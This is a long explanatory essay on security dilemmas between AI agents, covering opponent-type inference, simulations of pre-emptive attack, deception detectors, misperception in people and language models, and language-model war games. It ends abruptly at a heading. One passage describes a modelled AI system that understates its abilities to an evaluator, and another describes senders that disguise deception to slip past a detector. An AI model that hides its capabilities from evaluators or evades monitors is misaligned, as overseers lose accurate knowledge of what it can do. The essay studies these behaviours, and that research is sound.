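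For agents with owners, defensive realism looks like the better guide, since the most likely response to a power grab is that someone switches the agent off. Competition among these agents also differs from competition among states because customers choose which agents stay in use, and few will keep one that attacks their suppliers. For advanced agents without owners, the answer depends mostly on whether rivals can respond before a lead becomes decisive. If rivals need a month to respond and a lead becomes decisive in a week, fear of provoking them won't restrain an agent.

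## Can an agent tell a security-seeker from an expansionist?

An agent that knew its neighbour's type could choose between reassurance and firmness with some confidence. In practice it has to infer the type from the neighbour's behaviour, and a frightened security-seeker often acts like an expansionist.

### What one act reveals

An act is evidence of an agent's type only if security-seekers and expansionists would choose it at different rates. Suppose the carrier's network agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the retailer's agent is an expansionist, and has estimates of what each type would do on a given night.

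| What the carrier's agent sees | Expansionists that do it | Security-seekers that do it | Chance of an expansionist afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scan of its machines | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| No scan | 10% | 40% | 6% |
| Copying of customer records | 30% | 1% | 88% |

Of 100 such agents, 18 expansionists and 48 security-seekers would scan, so expansionists account for 18 of the 66 scans, or 27%. A scan hardly changes the estimate because a worried defender would scan too. Copying the records raises it a great deal, even though most expansionists don't do it on any given night, because a security-seeker almost never has a reason to.

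Scans on different nights are probably not separate evidence, because a security-seeker with a lasting worry scans every night, and the ninth scan then adds little to the first. If they were separate, each scan would multiply the odds of an expansionist by 1.5, and nine scans on nine nights would take the estimate past 90%. The carrier's agent can also affect how often the other side scans. If it retaliates after the second scan, a security-seeker may become so alarmed that it also scans 90% of the time. Both types then scan equally often, so further scans don't help tell them apart. An observer that overlooks its own part in frightening the other side will keep raising its estimate anyway.

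Because fear is a belief and greed is a preference, the observer has to work out both what the other agent believes and what it wants. A security-seeker can help by choosing acts that an expansionist would lose too much by imitating. But an expansionist that understands how the observer is judging it can deliberately hold back to hide its aims.

### Striking first destroys the evidence

An agent that always strikes first never sees what its neighbour would have done. Suppose a strike disables the neighbour before it can move and is worth 0.3 whatever the neighbour's type. Holding back is worth 1 if the neighbour is peaceful and −1 if it is an expansionist. If the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the neighbour is an expansionist, holding back is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so an agent that cares only about the present strikes. Because the strike reveals nothing about the neighbour's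 type, the agent's estimate is still 40% the next day, and it strikes again.

Over two rounds, striking both times earns 0.6. Holding back in the first round earns 0.2 on average and shows the neighbour's type. The agent can then hold back again if the neighbour was peaceful and strike if it was not, earning another 0.72 on average. The total is 0.92, so the test comes out ahead by the second round. If misplaced trust lost the agent 4 instead of 1, the test would need five rounds to come out ahead, and if it were fatal, there might be no later rounds to use what the agent learned.

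An easier test may be for the carrier to leave a file of fake customer records where the other agent can reach it. A security-seeker checking for weaknesses has little reason to copy the file.

### How agents model their opponents

The simplest opponent model is a library of types. A designer lists the types of opponent the agent may meet and how each would behave, and the agent updates the probability of each type after every act by the opponent, as in the table above. This works quickly if the list is complete. If the opponent's true type is missing, the agent still settles on the listed type that fits best, sometimes with great confidence.

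Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to goals. The agent considers many possible goals, works out how a competent opponent would pursue each one, and favours the goals that make the observed acts likely:

P(goal | acts) ∝ P(acts | goal) × P(goal).

Suppose the retailer's agent comes across both the customer records and a list of the carrier's unrepaired machines, and reads only the list. A defensive motive explains that choice better than an intent to steal. But inferring motive from such choices assumes the agent is competent, because an agent that opens the wrong folder by mistake looks the same as one that wanted what was inside.

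Nested reasoning adds the opponent's own model of the agent, as in "I think that you think that I will attack". Researchers usually number the levels. A level-0 agent has no model of anyone, a level-1 agent treats its opponent as level 0, a level-2 agent treats its opponent as level 1, and so on. The carrier's agent must be at least level 2 to consider that the retailer's agent is scanning out of fear of the carrier. At level 1, it assumes that the retailer's agent has no model of the carrier, so it can't recognize a security dilemma even when it is in one.

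### A simulation of nested reasoning and fear

In a Hobbesian trap, one side attacks because it fears that the other will. Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, simulated two civilisations in space that cannot communicate and that plan with nested beliefs. The set-up could represent any two agents whose strength grows at different speeds.

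Each of the two civilisations has a technology level that rises along an S-shaped curve and determines how far it can see and strike. At each step, one civilisation is picked at random and can attack, hide or do nothing. Hiding makes it look less advanced than it is. An attack always succeeds against a weaker target within range and sends the target back to the start of its development. Each civilisation knows where the other is but gets only noisy readings of its technology level.

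Kuusela and Roy set a civilisation's payoff for being destroyed at −1 and varied its payoff for attacking between −0.2 and 0.1. Attacks were rare when the payoff for attacking was negative. When it was positive, about half of all actions were attacks, because the stronger civilisation attacked nearly every time its turn came.

The next case was a stronger civilisation that might soon fall behind a weaker one. "Selfish" civilisations lost nothing by attacking, but they were not quite expansionists because they gained nothing from it either. "Weakly universalist" civilisations lost 0.1, which represents a mild moral reluctance and makes them security-seekers.

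| Stronger civilisation | Level 1 | Level 2, sure of the other's preferences | Level 2, with 50% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Always attacked if it might fall behind | Always attacked | Not tested |
| Weakly universalist | Attacked more often the surer it was of falling behind | Never attacked | Attacked in up to about 23% of runs |

A level-1 civilisation expects its neighbour to move at random, so it expects that a neighbour that becomes stronger may attack at any time. A level-2 civilisation that knows its neighbour is also reluctant to attack can infer that the neighbour, once ahead, will have nothing to fear from it and therefore no reason to attack.

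In the last column, each civilisation thought there was a 50% chance that the other was selfish. A selfish neighbour that pulled ahead would be dangerous, so the stronger side sometimes struck early. If a strike permanently removed the danger, giving up 0.1 to avoid a loss of 1 would make sense once the risk of destruction exceeded 10%. Since there is a 50% chance that the neighbour is harmless, the chance that a selfish neighbour would destroy the other side would have to exceed 20%.

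The highest attack rate was about 23%, with a margin of error of just under 25 percentage points, so the pattern across settings is more convincing than any single figure. When the stronger side thought it at least 75% likely that it would fall behind, it attacked in 14% to 23% of runs, depending on what it thought its neighbour expected. When it put the likelihood at 50% to 75%, it attacked in 3% to 6% of runs, and below 50% it never attacked. The weaker side hid in 31% to 50% of runs when it was unsure of the other's preferences, compared with at most 8% when it knew them.

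The title of Kuusela and Roy's paper blames higher-order reasoning, but in their data much of the effect comes from doubt about intent. When reluctant civilisations knew each other's preferences, going from level 1 to level 2 stopped them from attacking. Some attacks returned when they were unsure of those preferences. Kuusela and Roy tested this doubt only at level 2, but it would not have changed a level-1 civilisation's behaviour, because a level-1 civilisation expects its neighbour to move at random whatever the neighbour wants. The title is defensible in a narrow sense, since a civilisation has to model its neighbour as having preferences before it can worry about what they are.

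The stronger side also had no chance to learn in the simulation. In both the certainty and the doubt experiments, Kuusela and Roy computed only the best first move from a given set of beliefs. A civilisation that could watch its neighbour, or send a simple message such as "I am not a threat", might strike less often. It would also have more reason to wait if its target could survive a first strike and hit back.

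### When deep reasoning misreads a simple partner

Deeper reasoning can also cause errors if the partner is simpler than the model assumes. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) showed this with simulated players of a bargaining game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money. If the receiver accepts, they split it as proposed. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing.

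Alon and colleagues simulated two kinds of level-0 sender (level −1 in their numbering, which runs one lower than the numbering used here). One makes random offers. The other starts low, then offers more after a rejection and less after an acceptance. A level-1 receiver can usually tell from the first offer which kind it faces. It accepts what it can get from the random sender, which it can't influence, and rejects the other's offers until they improve.

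A level-2 sender exploits this by opening with a fairly generous offer, as a random sender might, and then offering very little. The level-1 receiver concludes that the sender is random and accepts. A level-3 receiver expects this trick and resists it by pretending to be harder to please than it is.

The same level-3 receiver does badly against simple senders. It needs an average of five rounds to recognise a truly random sender, compared with two for the level-1 receiver, because it suspects a trick. Its library also has no entry for a simple sender that responds to rejection. When such a sender opens with low offers, they don't look like the trick the receiver expects, so it concludes that the sender is random and accepts most offers. Because it rarely rejects any, it never learns that rejection would have brought better ones. This is a form of the first striker's trap, caused by too much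 acceptance instead of too much aggression.

When Alon and colleagues made all the players more erratic, the level-3 receiver attributed random offers to a benign sender making mistakes. It suspected deception only when it interpreted the randomness as deliberate.

The simulations support the claim that deep reasoners can misjudge harmless partners, but they don't show deep reasoners attacking them. The receiver's worst mistake was giving in to a partner it could have influenced, which is closer to appeasement in the deterrence model than to escalation in a spiral. The result also depends on a rigid rule that every agent must treat its partner as exactly one level below itself. Alon and colleagues suggest letting the agent assign some probability to every lower level, though this would take much more computation. The carrier's agent would then keep "this is a routine script" as a possible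 explanation alongside more elaborate ones.

### Detecting a disguised opponent

A shallow agent has the opposite weakness, since it cannot represent a partner that reasons more deeply than it does. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) uses the bargaining game to study a defence against this weakness. A random sender is equally likely to make any of 11 offers, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so every sequence of 12 offers is equally likely, including one generous offer followed by 11 tiny ones. A level-1 receiver using Bayes's rule has no reason to abandon the "random" explanation when it sees that sequence. The deceptive sender ended up with 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected it to keep.

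The detector adds two checks to Bayes's rule. The first tests whether the offers are typical of any type in the library. The receiver simulates 200 sequences for each type and compresses them with gzip, a file-compression program. A run of identical offers compresses far better than random ones, which exposes the impostor. The second check compares the receiver's total earnings with what it should have earned from each type. If no type passes both checks, the receiver punishes the sender by rejecting every later offer, even if it doesn't understand the deception.

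The deceptive senders in the simulation knew about the detector, so they varied their offers and were more generous overall, which narrowed the gap between the two sides' earnings. The sender with the highest demands took part only when the detector was lax. The other kept posing as random and stayed just inside the limits for as long as that was profitable.

The detector's strictness affects which of the two failures is more likely. A lax detector lets an impostor profit, as in the deterrence model. A strict one flags truly random senders, so the receiver punishes partners that meant no harm, as in the spiral model. The strictest settings also cost the receiver money against a deceiver, because they ended a relationship that still benefited it. The punishment never ends, and a type that the detector has ruled out stays ruled out. Alon and colleagues justify this by assuming that types don't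 change. For agents that developers retrain, a rule like this could turn one false alarm into a permanent conflict.

Deception can also make even honest behaviour uninformative. In *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Alon summarises earlier work on a buyer who misleads a seller by pretending to prefer the item it wants less of the two on offer. A seller that sees through this stops drawing conclusions from any of the buyer's choices, including honest ones. Alon regards matching an agent's depth of reasoning to its partner and situation as an unsolved problem.

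### When the two sides think they are in different games

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's models assume common knowledge, but some newer formal tools don't. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) represents a situation as a tree of diagrams. The top diagram shows the real game, the next level shows each agent's version of it, the level below that shows what each agent thinks the other's version is, and so on.

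Foxabbott and colleagues give the example of an AI system under evaluation. The human evaluator already knows how capable the system is and wants to find out whether it reports its abilities honestly. The system thinks that the evaluator doesn't know and will reject a highly capable system. If it is highly capable, it therefore understates its abilities, and the evaluator notices the lie and refuses to deploy it, although an honest report would have led to deployment. This outcome is not an equilibrium of the real game or of the game the system thinks it is in, so studying either one alone would not predict it. Foxabbott and colleagues predict it by starting with the deepest belief in the tree, finding the best reply to it, and working upwards one level at a time. They leave tests on real AI systems to later work.

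Trencsenyi (2025), in *Hypergame Rationalisability*, reasons back from an outcome to the beliefs that would make it rational. A hypergame is a set of games, one for each player's view of the situation. Trencsenyi's program lists possible views and keeps those in which the observed moves are rational. For mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, it found four combinations of a player's own preferences and the preferences that player attributes to the other. Each player could hold any of the four, which gives 16 pairs. An observer who saw only the cooperation could not tell which pair had produced it.

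The search gave a single answer for the fall of France in 1940. The French high command had considered German attacks on the Maginot Line or in the north, and reinforced the north. Germany attacked through the Ardennes, which made sense if its commanders expected the French to go north. But the answer was unique only because Trencsenyi fixed both sides' preferences in advance, and an observer facing a possible expansionist doesn't know the other side's preferences.

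### Learning in the stag hunt

Many AI agents have no explicit model of their opponent. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned more reward. It must also explore, sometimes choosing an action that currently looks worse, to find out what works. When two such learners play a stag hunt, neither can distinguish the other's exploration from a turn to hostility.

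Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, worked out when this destroys cooperation. Let a successful joint hunt pay 4, a hare pay 3 regardless of what the partner does, and a lone stag hunter get 0. Hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the partner does so with a probability of at least

(3 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 75%.

This is Acemoglu and Wolitzky's limit on mistrust for a game with no first-strike advantage, which is 25% here. If the learner is near the threshold, a few exploratory moves by its partner can push it below. Everything the learner learns after that favours hunting hare, and in the model cooperation doesn't recover.

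Risk aversion makes this worse, because hunting the stag is the risky action and a risk-averse learner values it less. If the learner subtracts a fifth of the standard deviation from each action's average payoff, its partner has to cooperate about 83% of the time, instead of 75%, before the learner prefers to hunt the stag.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a stag hunt that unfolds over several moves. The most risk-averse pairs hunted hares and earned a combined return of about 20, while less cautious pairs earned about 60. But the risk-averse pairs lost little when a partner began to behave erratically, because hunting hares doesn't require a partner's help.

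The learning algorithm matters too. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), pairs of standard AI learners settled on hunting hares in a single-round version of the game, while most pairings that included a simulated human settled on hunting the stag. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), three algorithms settled on the stag in all 30 runs, and the others did not consistently. A player in either game should hunt the stag if its partner is more than 50% likely to, so a difference in that threshold can't explain the different results. Neither result supports the claim that reinforcement learners in general are too fearful to cooperate.

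Ganguly and colleagues propose that a learner should change its behaviour more slowly when its partner is hard to predict. They multiply each update by

1 / (1 + βp(1 − p)),

where p is the partner's estimated rate of cooperation and β sets the strength of the effect. With β = 4, a partner that cooperates half the time halves the size of each update, while a partner that cooperates 95% of the time reduces it by only 16%. Their method kept cooperation near 100% under noise that ruined it for standard learners, although it failed when the partner's behaviour changed too drastically. A partner that cooperates 5% of the time also reduces the update by 16%, so the agent can still learn that an opponent is consistently hostile. It learns most slowly from one that mixes cooperation with attacks, which an expansionist could exploit.

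### Agents that shape what their opponents learn

If an opponent is learning, an agent can infer what kind of opponent it is and also influence what kind it becomes, which researchers call opponent shaping. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reviews two early methods. LOLA, from 2018, gave an agent a model of how its opponent learns, so the agent could account for how its own moves would change the opponent's next update. M-FOS, from 2022, shaped opponents without such a model. Two LOLA agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move.

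*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) extended shaping to language models, using two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, as learner and shaper. The learner updated after every 20 rounds. The shaper received a running count of past outcomes and updated only after every five learner updates. This slower schedule rewarded the shaper for moves that improved its results by changing how the learner played.

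In each run of chicken between two ordinary learners, one ended up yielding while the other drove on. A shaper steered its opponent into yielding. In the stag hunt, shaping helped the pair coordinate and raised their joint payoff. The same ability therefore enabled exploitation in chicken and cooperation in the stag hunt. Garcia Segura and colleagues used a small model and an opponent that retrained constantly, so the results are weak evidence about large models whose training has finished.

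An agent's type is harder to infer when another agent has shaped its behavior. If the carrier's agent has taught the retailer's agent to back down, it will see the retailer's agent back down regardless of what that agent originally wanted. An outsider that sees only this learned behavior may conclude that the retailer's agent is weak and try to exploit it.

An agent can also adapt without retraining. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models, a family that includes language models, against a varied set of partners. The models learned to infer what kind of partner they had from its moves within an episode and to respond well. They also learned to cooperate without any built-in assumptions about how partners learn. Training against varied partners serves much the same purpose as giving an agent a long library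 of types, and it has a similar weakness, because a model trained against few patient expansionists may mistake one for a security-seeker.

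## Which errors of perception do people and machines share?

The agents in the formal models misjudge each other because their evidence is noisy or their list of possible opponents is incomplete. People also misjudge each other for psychological reasons, and better evidence doesn't always correct these errors. The evidence so far suggests that language models don't share at least one of these psychological errors, a readiness to see malice, even though they learn from text that people wrote.

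### The illusion of transparency

People overestimate how easily others can tell what they are thinking or feeling. In one study in *The illusion of transparency* (Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec, 1998), volunteers answered questions in front of others, lying or telling the truth according to a card only they could see. The liars expected about half of their audience to catch them, but only about a quarter did. In another study, volunteers tried to keep a straight face while tasting five drinks, one of them foul. They expected about half of the observers to spot the foul one, but just over a third did. Gilovich and colleagues suggest that people start from their own vivid experience and don't adjust enough for the fact that others can't feel it.

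The illusion of transparency also affects people who, unlike liars, want to be understood, as a peaceful government usually does. Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003) found that experienced negotiators who were trying to convey some of their preferences overestimated how well their partners could read them.

Suppose a government builds warships for defence and then sees its neighbour arm. It thinks that 20 of every 100 such neighbours are expansionists, 18 of whom would arm, and that the other 80 are security-seekers. A security-seeker would arm 10% of the time if it knew the ships were defensive and 80% of the time if it didn't. If the government assumes that all 80 security-seekers know, it expects only 8 of them to arm, and puts the chance that its neighbour is an expansionist at 18 in 26, or 69%. If only half of them know, 36 security-seekers arm, and the correct figure is 18 in 54,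 or 33%. The government updates its estimate correctly, but it starts from a false belief about how it looks to others. Acheson's remark about the guilty fleeing rests on the same assumption.

The illusion can also weaken deterrence. A defender that thinks its resolve is obvious may see no need to issue a warning, and a challenger may take its silence for reluctance to fight.

### Other errors that Jervis described

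In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis argued that leaders see the other side as more unified and deliberate than it is, so they mistake accidents and confusion for policy. For example, during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, which looked to Washington like a deliberate escalation by the Kremlin. Leaders also misjudge their own influence. When the other side behaves well, they credit their own policy, but when it behaves badly, they blame its hostility and overlook anything they did to provoke it.

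People also fit new evidence to old beliefs. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state for most of the 1950s, was convinced of Soviet bad faith. When the Soviet Union announced large troop cuts in 1956, he attributed them to economic weakness rather than to a wish for better relations. Jervis did not think this habit was always irrational, because nobody could act if every ambiguous report overturned their beliefs.

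Consulting advisers may not help correct misperceptions. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which groups changed their view of an adversary's resolve less than individuals did after receiving new information.

Wishful thinking may lead a challenger that badly needs a victory to expect its target to give way, or an appeaser to expect that one more concession will be enough. But Jervis thought the evidence for wishful thinking was weaker than people commonly assume, because those who see what they hope to see often had other reasons to expect it.

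| Error | Failure it favours |
|---|---|
| Thinking one's own peacefulness is obvious | Spiral |
| Thinking one's own resolve is obvious | Failed deterrence |
| Mistaking accidents for plans | Spiral |
| Overlooking one's own provocation | Spiral |
| Fitting evidence to old beliefs | Spiral if the old belief is that the other side is hostile; failed deterrence if it is that the other side is harmless |
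| Wishful thinking | Failed deterrence |

Hurried people also seem to lean towards the deterrence model. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue in *Shooting from the Hip* that people are more inclined towards retaliation and the deterrence model when they rely on intuition, and towards diplomacy when they think carefully. They found support in an experiment that put people under time pressure and in a text analysis of US foreign policy officials during the Cold War. If they are right, a leader with minutes to decide is more likely to respond firmly, even when the adversary is only frightened.

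### Does imagining the other side's view help?

An obvious remedy is to ask people to look at the dispute from the other side. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, tested this in a survey experiment with members of the public in China and the United States. They found evidence of security dilemma thinking in both countries, especially among the Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective often led people to favour escalation over cooperation. This may be because someone who already believes that the other side is hostile simply imagines a hostile government in more detail.

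The evidence is mixed. *Patriotism or Pressure* (2025), which reanalyses survey and experimental data from the two countries, reports that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation. But little of that effect came from changes in how people saw the security dilemma, and nationalism predicted hawkish views more consistently. Perspective-taking therefore doesn't look like a dependable remedy.

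Leaders probably do not respond very differently from the public. In an earlier study, Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the gap between the two groups.

### Do language models know how clear their messages are?

To test the illusion of transparency directly, researchers could have one model explain an act to another and predict whether the other would understand, then compare the prediction with what the receiver understood. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

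The closest work is probably *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026), in which Yang, Deen and colleagues sent the same factual questions to five open-weight models (models anyone can download) and checked whether each understood what was being asked. The best model misread 1.7% of the questions and the worst 10.7%, although much of the worst model's higher rate came from how it treated the last option on the answer list. A judge that saw only the questions was little better than chance at predicting which ones a model would misread, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

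Rewriting the questions cut misreadings from 4.2% to 2.3%, mostly by adding a line specifying the kind of answer wanted. This suggests that misreadings are hard to foresee but sometimes easy to prevent. It does not show that models overrate their own clarity, because the original questions came from a fixed template and no sender had to predict how well it would be understood.

Models that work together sometimes write unclear messages. *PARLEY* (2026) gives pairs of agents puzzles in which each holds information the other lacks, and attributes 17.4% of failures to ambiguous, wordy or redundant communication. In one case, a checking tool reported that the two agents' grids still differed in one place. Both agents declared a perfect match and blamed the tool, much as Dulles explained away the Soviet troop cuts.

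### Do models credit others with their own knowledge?

People who know something tend to overestimate how likely others are to know it, an error psychologists call the curse of knowledge. In a classic test, a girl puts her violin in one box and someone moves it to another while she is away. Adults who know where it went tend to overestimate the chance that she will look there. Van Boven and colleagues ruled this out as the full explanation for their negotiators' illusion, but either error can lead a government to forget that its neighbour doesn't know why it built its ships.

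In *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, Yongsatianchot (2026) gave models a version of the violin test. GPT-5 showed no bias, while the older GPT-4o was worse at reasoning about what others believed.

Newer models do not always do better, however. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses a word game in which one player gives hints about a code. The hint-giver's partner knows four secret keywords that help to decode the hints, but an eavesdropper does not. In one test, the hint-giver had to predict what the eavesdropper would guess. A hint-giver that always expects the eavesdropper to succeed is acting as if the eavesdropper knew the keywords. Across this and two related tests, the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did significantly worse than older models.

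A model may also correctly identify what another party can perceive and still fail to act on it. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), each model played a character who could not hear or understand something said nearby. Across 11 open-weight models, characters used the hidden information more often than guessing would explain, by 67 percentage points for speech in a foreign language and 72 for inaudible speech. Yet most of the models answered correctly when asked what the character could perceive. Five of six proprietary models rarely made the error.

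If this carries over to the two network agents, the retailer's agent could correctly state that the carrier's agent has no record of the odd traffic, but then respond to the carrier's countermeasures as though that agent had one. Nobody seems to have tested for this in a conflict. Zhang found that role-playing models stopped leaking when they received only what their character could observe. That fix is harder to apply to an agent that needs its own private information to do its job. A developer could instead give a second model only what the carrier's agent has seen and have it predict how that agent will interpret the scan.

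### Do models see malice in ambiguous acts?

Aggressive children and people with paranoia tend to read too much hostile intent into what others do. The language models tested in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) erred in the opposite direction. Given a story about a doctor who reports a colleague for billing fraud, ten models attributed to the doctor less desire to harm or embarrass the colleague than people did.

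The difference was larger when people and a model explained a similar story in their own words. In that story, an employee learns that colleagues have misled customers and either reports them or stays silent.

| Who explained the employee's behaviour | Answers that mentioned malice |
|---|---|
| People | 8.5–16.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight model | 0–1% |
| Gemma 4 12B, after a sentence giving the employee a grudge | 55–93% |

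Training might have taught the model not to express its suspicions, so Wu and Shi also examined its internal activity while it rated the doctor. They used a probe, a simple statistical tool trained to detect a particular motive in that activity. The probe's reading for intent to harm was only 0.10 to 0.16 when the doctor reported the fraud inside the clinic or to the authorities, on a scale where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright. The model therefore does not seem to have had a strong suspicion that it left out of its ratings, so telling it to be more candid would probably not help.

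A charitable default like this makes failed deterrence more likely, because an agent that seldom considers malice may mistake an intruder's scan for a routine audit. But models may read a rival differently from a whistleblower, and the grudge result shows how quickly a model's reading can change. A developer who tells an agent to watch for attackers may give it a similar reason for suspicion. No published study seems to compare how often models and people see hostility in the same ambiguous act by a rival agent.

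Models may also judge others more harshly than themselves. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that two models used group statistics to judge a person, then condemned someone else as inaccurate and immoral for doing the same. An agent with this double standard could regard its own scan as prudent and an identical scan by its neighbour as aggressive. The test concerned gender and occupations, so its relevance to security is speculative.

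### Assuming that the other agent reasons alike

People who expect a foreign government to reason as they would are making a mistake that analysts call mirror-imaging. Language models can make a similar mistake. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), for example, GPT-5.2 expected limited moves from an opponent that was deliberately escalating.

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested what 28 models expect of other players in a game where each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do so, they all pick 0. For 21 of the models, the typical guess was 20 against humans but 0 against other AI models. The average guess against AI models fell slightly, from 5.4 to 3.7, when the instructions described those models as "like you".

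Kim interprets this as a sign of self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models assume AI players are highly rational, which is often false. GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guessed 50 whoever it was playing, so the best guess in a large group of such players would be about 33. In a conflict, an agent that expects flawless reasoning might mistake another agent's blunder for a plan, as leaders do in Jervis's account. The deep reasoners in Alon and colleagues' simulations similarly suspected that random offers were a trick.

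Models may also rely more on what someone tells them about an opponent than on how it behaves. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, found that four models could match an opponent's depth of reasoning when given a description of it, but their accuracy fell sharply when they had to infer the depth from 30 past moves. A wrong description in an agent's instructions could therefore be hard for the agent to correct by watching its opponent.

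An AI agent that assumes another agent thinks as it does is sometimes correct. Two copies of one model with similar instructions may reason in nearly the same way, which no two governments can count on. The assumption becomes dangerous when the other agent is a different model, or the same model with a different goal.

### Which errors come from human text?

The double standard looks like an error that models could have learned from people, who show it too. It is less clear whether the models' charitable readings come from the original training text or from later training. Wu and Shi tried to compare Gemma with a version that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, but that version's ratings were too close together to be informative.

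Other errors look more specific to machines. When only the layout of the data describing a scene changed in Zhang's role-playing tests, one model's use of speech its character had not heard rose from 0 to 62 percentage points above guessing. A person would be unlikely to reveal secrets because someone had rearranged the same facts on a page. A seemingly minor change to a log format could likewise make two agents more or less prone to conflict.

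Chains of agents can also preserve errors that people would normally catch. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, cites a finding that people in conversation stop to clear up a problem about once every 1.4 minutes. The paper also gives a hypothetical case in which a head of state asks an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry, without specifying whether the ministry should prepare an action or carry it out. The assistant chooses the more drastic reading. The ministry's assistant takes the letter for an order, and the minister takes that assistant's blunt summary as a sign of urgency. Each misunderstanding is ordinary, but nobody asks what the head of state meant.

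## Do language-model agents attack out of fear?

A model's opinion of another agent matters only if the model acts on it. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of the same model play a repeated security dilemma. In each round, two copies simultaneously chose whether to attack or do nothing. The game ended when either copy attacked, or after ten rounds if neither did, but Chupilkin told the agents only that the number of rounds was unknown.

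The instructions ranked the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, using words rather than numbers. Attacking while the other agent did nothing was best, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacked. Chupilkin also ran versions with a third agent, with an announcement that there would be exactly ten rounds, and with public messages. Each of four models played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games.

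| Share of games ending in war | Basic game | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

In the basic game, GPT-5 almost always went to war with its copy and Sonnet never did, so the average war rate of 65% is not typical of either model. Of the 52 wars in that game, 51 began in the first round. Pairs that avoided war in that round nearly always stayed at peace to the end. Even when the agents knew which round would be the last, 60 of the 80 wars began in the first round.

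The agents became more aggressive with three players. The share that attacked rose from 49% in the basic game to 62%. Wars were likely to become more common even without this change, because a third agent could also start one.

The agents' written reasons often sound like fear. GPT-5 explained a first-round attack by saying that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Sonnet did nothing in the first round "to signal cooperation" and find out whether the other agent would do the same.

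### Fear or temptation?

In a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, fear and temptation are both reasons to attack. With three agents, GPT-5 gave both reasons, writing that attacking "gives my best outcome" if the others do nothing and "avoids my worst" if any of them attacks. The instructions in effect give each agent an expansionist's preferences for that round, whatever the model would otherwise prefer.

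Repetition could change this, but the instructions don't specify whether payoffs add up across rounds. Suppose they do, and a peaceful round is worth 3, attacking a peaceful opponent 4, mutual attack 2 and being caught off guard 1. Ten peaceful rounds earn 30, while attacking in the first round earns at most 4. An agent that expected ten rounds, and lasting peace if it survived the first, should attack at once only if it thought its opponent was more than 96% likely to attack in the first round. If only the final outcome counts, the agent should attack whatever it expects its opponent to do.

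The models seem to have interpreted the instructions differently. In one game, GPT-5 wrote that attacking "strictly dominates" doing nothing, which is true if the payoff counts once. Sonnet wrote of giving up "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes", which makes sense only if payoffs add up over time. Some of the gap between GPT-5 and Sonnet may therefore come from an unclear rule rather than a difference in fear.

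The games with a known end show temptation more clearly. Two security-seekers who trusted each other would have no reason to attack in the last round of a stag hunt, but they would in a prisoner's dilemma. Each therefore has a reason to attack one round earlier, then one before that. Gemini reasoned backwards through all ten rounds and concluded that it should attack immediately. This is a kind of fear, but of an opponent that really does stand to gain by attacking.

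Chupilkin also sorted the agents' written reasoning by the phrases it contained. In the basic game, 28% of entries were mainly about precaution or pre-emption, and 51% were about cooperating while the end of the game was unknown. These percentages don't measure what share of attacks came from fear, because a peaceful game produces 20 entries and a first-round war produces only two. If every agent wrote one entry per round, there were 666 entries, about 186 of them precautionary. Only 79 entries accompanied an attack, so more than 100 of the precautionary entries must have accompanied a decision not to attack.

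The entries may not explain the choices, because the required reply format put the action first and the reasoning last. The model may have written the reasoning to justify a move it had already picked. Chupilkin likewise warns against assuming that the logs accurately show how the models think.

This game can show pre-emption but not a spiral, whatever the motive for attacking. Neither player can arm, probe or make an ambiguous move that the other might misread, and the first attack ends the game before the other player can respond.

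### What the messages changed

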